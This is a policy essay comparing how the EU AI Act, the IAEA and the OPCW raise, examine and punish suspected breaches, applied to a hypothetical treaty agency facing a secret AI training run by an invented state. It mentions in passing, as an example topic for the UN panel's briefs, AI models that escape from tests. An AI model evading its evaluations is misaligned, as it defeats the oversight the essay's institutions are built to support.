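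A referral to the Security Council can come long after a finding of breach. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 and referred the case almost 15 months later, on 9 September 2026. The draft of the June 2025 resolution, which PBS quoted, cited years of failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. After the finding, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged ones ever since, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. The referral was Iran's first in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

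The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a faster way to establish facts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure. The inspected country may get only 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31), with the accusing and accused countries barred from voting, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

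The OPCW's inspectors then report what they found and how much access they had, and the Council judges whether there was a breach. Under the convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, decisions of substance need two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, although OPCW's *Executive Council* explains that the Council has generally worked by consensus. The Conference, where every member has a seat, decides on the heaviest consequences, though no rule lets it expel a member. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance* shows that the Conference can suspend a country's rights or recommend joint measures against it, and must take especially grave cases to the UN.

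| | EU rules for models | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a suspicion | AI Office, expert panel, companies that build on the model | Inspectors | Any member state, or the staff |
| Who establishes the facts | AI Office or its evaluators | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| Who decides whether there is a breach | Commission | Board of 35 states | Council of 41 states |
| Who decides on consequences | Commission | Board, General Conference or Security Council | Council, Conference or Security Council |
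| What independent experts do | Send alerts that require a decision | Nothing in the statute's compliance procedure | Advise on science |

UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the convention with clearly dividing responsibilities among its organs. However, no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Accusing another state can damage relations and invite an accusation in return, so governments have reasons to keep their suspicions to themselves. That is a good argument for letting independent experts raise the alarm as well.

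### What the UN's AI panel may do

The UN already has a panel of AI experts, but it can't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. They can also write briefs on particular topics and update the Assembly up to twice a year. The panel does not cover military AI.

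The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the panel as an "early-warning system". The experts could publish a brief on models that escape from tests, for example, but nobody would have to answer it, and the panel has no right to demand documents from a developer or a government. The FAQ also says that the panel won't set rules or enforce standards.

The UN panel is in one respect more independent than the EU's, because UN staff support its work without directing it and no one at the UN has to approve its findings. Its finances are less secure, because the secretariat has to rely on existing resources and voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027.

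Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa told reporters that the UN panel's first report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule is sensible for a summary of research but would be a poor one for alerts, since a real danger may first show up in evidence that many experts still doubt.

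The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, opposed this panel even though the panel can't send it questions. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Paraguay and the United States cast the two votes against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

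### Which European features could a treaty copy?

The EU's scientific panel can, by majority vote, issue an alert that forces the AI Office to decide whether to act on a model. Neither of the older agencies gives outsiders this power. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is made up of independent experts, but it advises on technology and has no procedure for reporting a suspected breach.

A treaty would need only a few lines to let experts issue alerts, but the alerts would work only if the experts had evidence and felt safe using it. Most members of the EU panel have university jobs in democracies, while a scientist on an international panel who accused her own government might lose her job or her freedom. A secret ballot would help, as would the UN panel's limit of two members per nationality, because no government could then pressure more than 2 of the 40 voters at home.

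Treaties can set deadlines at least as short as the two weeks the AI Office has for an alert. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council must forward a request for clarification within 24 hours, and the state that receives it has ten days to answer.

A deadline works only if one official can decide alone and missing the date has some consequence. In the EU, a government can sue the Commission for failing to act. An agency without a court could instead have an inquiry open automatically if its staff didn't answer in time. A deadline would be much harder to impose on a council of governments, as the 15 months between the finding about Iran and the country's referral suggest.

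The Commission can question a provider directly and fine it for withholding answers. A treaty agency would normally have to get a company's records through that company's government. This could work well if the company had misled its regulators, because the government would want the facts too. If the government was the suspect, the agency would need evidence it could collect without that government's permission.

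*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes for this purpose. It also argues that inspectors can't check how anyone uses AI chips until they know where the chips are. An agency would therefore need a register of chips before it could make much use of its right to ask questions.

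The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert, which hardly hinders the Office because the Board can't stop it. In a treaty agency, the accused country might sit on the council, and early notice would give it time to move chips or delete records. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council learns of a request for a challenge inspection when the Director-General does, and its discussions may not delay the inspectors. An AI agency should adopt that rule instead of the European one.

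**A secretariat run by the staff** is the easiest of the six features to reproduce, because treaty bodies already have one. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the members of the Scientific Advisory Board after consulting states, and organises their work. But the European version gives staff too much control for an international AI agency. The EU panel needs its secretariat's agreement even to review its own rules of procedure, which the European Commission's regulation requires it to do at least every two years.

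Staff of a treaty agency would be under more pressure. The IAEA's Director General may not take instructions from outside the agency, but he works under the authority and control of the Board of Governors, which also decides whether to reappoint him. Governments that disliked alerts could press him to insist on a higher voting threshold. It would be safer to adopt the UN panel's rule that staff support the experts without directing them. The OPCW also limits its head to two terms, so governments can't use reappointment to pressure him in the second.

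An international agency could borrow the AI Act's combination of a fixed computing threshold and a power to designate models. The threshold may suit a treaty better than it suits the Act, because governments that distrust one another can agree on a number more easily than on a judgment. But a threshold depends on honest declarations and regular updates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take about a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁴, in two years.

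Amending the IAEA's statute takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members under their own constitutions, which is too slow for changing AI thresholds. Article III of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, offers a quicker method. The Director-General of its proposed AI agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council of 15 states approved it.

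Designating a model below the threshold would cause more trouble. In the EU, this is a decision about a company's product, but in a treaty agency the developer's home country would probably treat it as an accusation and lobby the council. The agency could let its experts propose a designation that took effect unless two-thirds of the council rejected it.

### What a treaty agency would lack

The AI Act binds developers directly, whereas a treaty on AI would bind governments, which would then have to bind their companies through national law. If a country passed a weak law or ignored its own, the agency could complain to the government but couldn't fine the developer. Governments may also protect their companies when they negotiate the treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. In *Global AI Regulation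 at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects it to have limited effect, partly because it exempts most private-sector activities.

A treaty can provide for a court. Disputes over the IAEA's statute, for example, go to the International Court of Justice unless the countries involved settle them or agree on another method. But a company can't bring a case there, so a developer harmed by a false finding would need its government to take up the matter. Novelli and colleagues warn that wealthy providers can use challenges in the EU's courts to delay the stricter rules. A treaty would have the same drawback, and a large state has more money for legal challenges than any company.

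The Commission gets much of its influence from being able to restrict access to the EU market, since a developer that defies it risks losing about 450 million potential customers. An international agency would have no market of its own. Its members could agree to shut out models from any country that broke the treaty, but each would have to keep that promise even when its own businesses wanted the models.

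The IAEA's founders relied on a different incentive, nuclear material and technical help that the agency could withdraw. The AI equivalent would be chips or computing time. Withdrawing them would have little effect on the countries that matter most. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

Political accountability would be weaker too, because the agency would have no equivalent of the European Parliament. The IAEA's Director General answers to its Board of Governors and General Conference, both made up entirely of government representatives. A citizen who thought an AI agency was ignoring a danger could complain only to their own government, which might itself be causing the danger.

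The EU also funds the AI Office from a common budget that no single government can cut off. Treaty bodies charge their members, largely according to the UN's scale of contributions, under which the United States and China together pay about 42%. In both the IAEA and the OPCW, a member loses its vote only when it owes at least two full years of contributions. Under the same rules, either country could withhold its contributions to an AI agency for almost two years and still vote on its decisions.

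### Judging members instead of companies

A company under investigation has no vote in Brussels, doesn't choose the commissioners, and stays subject to EU law as long as it sells in the EU. But a government in a treaty agency can vote, help choose the agency's head, and withdraw.

The most powerful governments would probably have permanent seats as well. The IAEA's statute reserves places on the agency's Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and *If Anyone Builds It* would give five of the 15 council seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. An agency can do little without the countries that have the technology, but reserving seats for them would also let the states most able to break an AI treaty help decide every case.

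The EU has a procedure for judging its own members, separate from the AI Act's rules on models. The Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. The designers of an international AI agency should study this procedure at least as closely as the one for alerts. But governments mostly comply because they value EU membership and accept the court's authority, and a new agency couldn't count on either.

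### Running one design against a powerful member

Suppose a treaty requires members to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations before it starts. The agency has an independent panel of 40 experts, its own staff and a council of 15 states, with these rules:

1. A majority of the experts (21) can flag a suspected breach by secret ballot.
2. The staff have two weeks to open an inquiry or close the case with published reasons. Questions don't stop the clock, and if the staff miss the date, an inquiry opens automatically.
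3. Inspectors go in unless three-quarters of the council (12 states) vote within 12 hours to stop them. The accused state has no vote.
4. The staff report the facts, including any refusal of access. Two-thirds of the council (10 states) must agree on whether there was a breach and what the consequences are. The accused state again has no vote.

Now suppose that Orland, an invented country, starts a secret training run on 1 March. It makes its own chips and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and that run at half speed on average:

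100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate, the run reaches 10²⁶ operations after two million seconds, or about 23 days.

- **10 March:** Satellite images and an engineer's testimony persuade 24 experts to flag the site.
- **24 March:** The staff open an inquiry on their last permitted day. The run passes 10²⁶ operations at about the same time.
- **25 March:** The staff order an inspection and Orland's allies try to stop it. They need 12 of the 14 states that can vote, so three governments are enough to keep the inspection going.
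- **26 March:** The inspectors arrive. Orland says that the data centre is a military site and refuses to let them in.

The features borrowed from the EU and the OPCW have worked so far. Orland could not block the alert, delay the staff's answer or win the vote on the inspection. But no rule can get the inspectors into the site if Orland refuses to admit them.

The IAEA has had this problem in Iran. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA's Board in September 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Inspectors who later regain access can't easily reconstruct what happened in their absence. Reconstructing what happened with an AI model could be even harder, because Orland could copy the finished weights to another building and wipe the original machines.

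Orland's military argument also bears on the treaty's scope, because if the treaty copied the military exemption in the AI Act or in the UN panel's terms, the agency would have no authority over the site. The chemical weapons treaty covers military sites but lets a country protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty. An AI agency would need a similar compromise, such as letting inspectors measure how much computation the chips had done without seeing what the computation was for.

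#### The vote on consequences

The staff have reported that Orland refused access and that the outside evidence points to an undeclared run. Orland can't vote and four of its allies abstain, so all ten remaining states have to agree. If one of them also abstains because it fears for its exports to Orland, the council can't even declare a breach.

A different voting rule would make this less likely. The IAEA's resolution on Iran passed with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The IAEA Board decides by a majority of those present and voting, so 23 votes were easily enough. Under the OPCW Council's rule of two-thirds of all members, the resolution would have needed 24 of 35 votes and failed by one. Some governments might have voted differently under another rule, but a powerful country can obtain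 an abstention much more easily than a vote against. An AI agency should therefore not count abstentions when it votes on whether there was a breach.

Even with enough votes, the council has few ways to hurt Orland. It can suspend Orland's rights in the agency, but Orland needs little help from the agency. A ban on chip sales won't stop Orland, because it makes its own chips. The council can refer the case to the Security Council, but Orland has a veto there. Russia and China also have vetoes there, and they were two of the three countries that opposed the Iran resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026). Orland can also stop paying its contributions, or give notice and leave the agency.

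The same rules would work much better against a small country that imports its chips. Its suppliers could stop deliveries within days, and it would have no veto. Weak countries would therefore have a good reason not to join an agency that would, in practice, enforce its rules only against them.

#### Possible repairs

The treaty could set some penalties in advance. If a country refused access, all members would have to stop selling it AI chips and exclude its models from their markets until the council voted to lift the measures. If Orland refused, the penalties would start without a vote, and it would need the council's votes to end them.

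The World Trade Organization has used a rule of this kind since 1995, under which members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it. The United States still obstructed the system by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. A treaty could prevent the same problem by keeping inspectors, experts and the Director-General in office until their successors take over.

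A more modest fix, which doesn't depend on the council, is for the AI agency to send every member a report whenever a country refuses access. The OPCW must do this with the final report of a challenge inspection. Governments that wanted to act against Orland could then do so together without waiting for ten votes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further. Its proposed agreement would start with diplomacy and sanctions but let members escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. Threatening a nuclear power in this way could be more dangerous than the training run, and Orland might not believe the threat.

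### Nearest precedent or misleading one?

One argument for treating the EU as the nearest precedent is that it is the only arrangement in which many countries have given one body binding powers over the developers of the most advanced models. The IAEA and the OPCW deal with materials that inspectors can weigh and seal. The AI Office has to judge software that changes every few months, as an international AI agency would, and it has help from experts who can force it to respond.

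The EU's experience is also relevant because private companies, not governments, currently train most of the leading models. An agency might spend much of its time checking companies' declarations with their governments' consent. Europe's rules on thresholds, evaluations and information requests are a better starting point for that work than a treaty on chemical weapons. Pooling expertise would also help most members. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, can't assess the most capable new models themselves, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

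The opposing view is that the European arrangement works, as far as it does, because of its political setting. EU countries had spent decades building a common market, budget and court before they gave the Commission power over AI models. That power also applies mainly to foreign companies, so they gave up much less than they would by opening their own military data centres. No alert, evaluation or fine was publicly known by early December 2026, so anyone who copied the arrangement would be copying a plan without public evidence that it works in practice.

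Each view is more convincing for a different part of the agency. Orland's case went wrong only after the staff had answered the experts, at the point where the EU would have turned to its courts and its market. The European rules are therefore a good guide to raising and examining a suspicion. The nuclear and chemical agencies are more useful guides to access and consequences, both as models and as warnings.

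This also suggests an order for building an agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the political will for its full plan doesn't exist and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building. A system in which experts send alerts and the agency's staff publish their answers would fit that first stage, because it would commit governments to very little. Countries could start without the United States or China, though the agency would then have to rely on public versions of most leading models and on whatever their developers chose to share. Inspections and automatic penalties could follow if the large powers joined.
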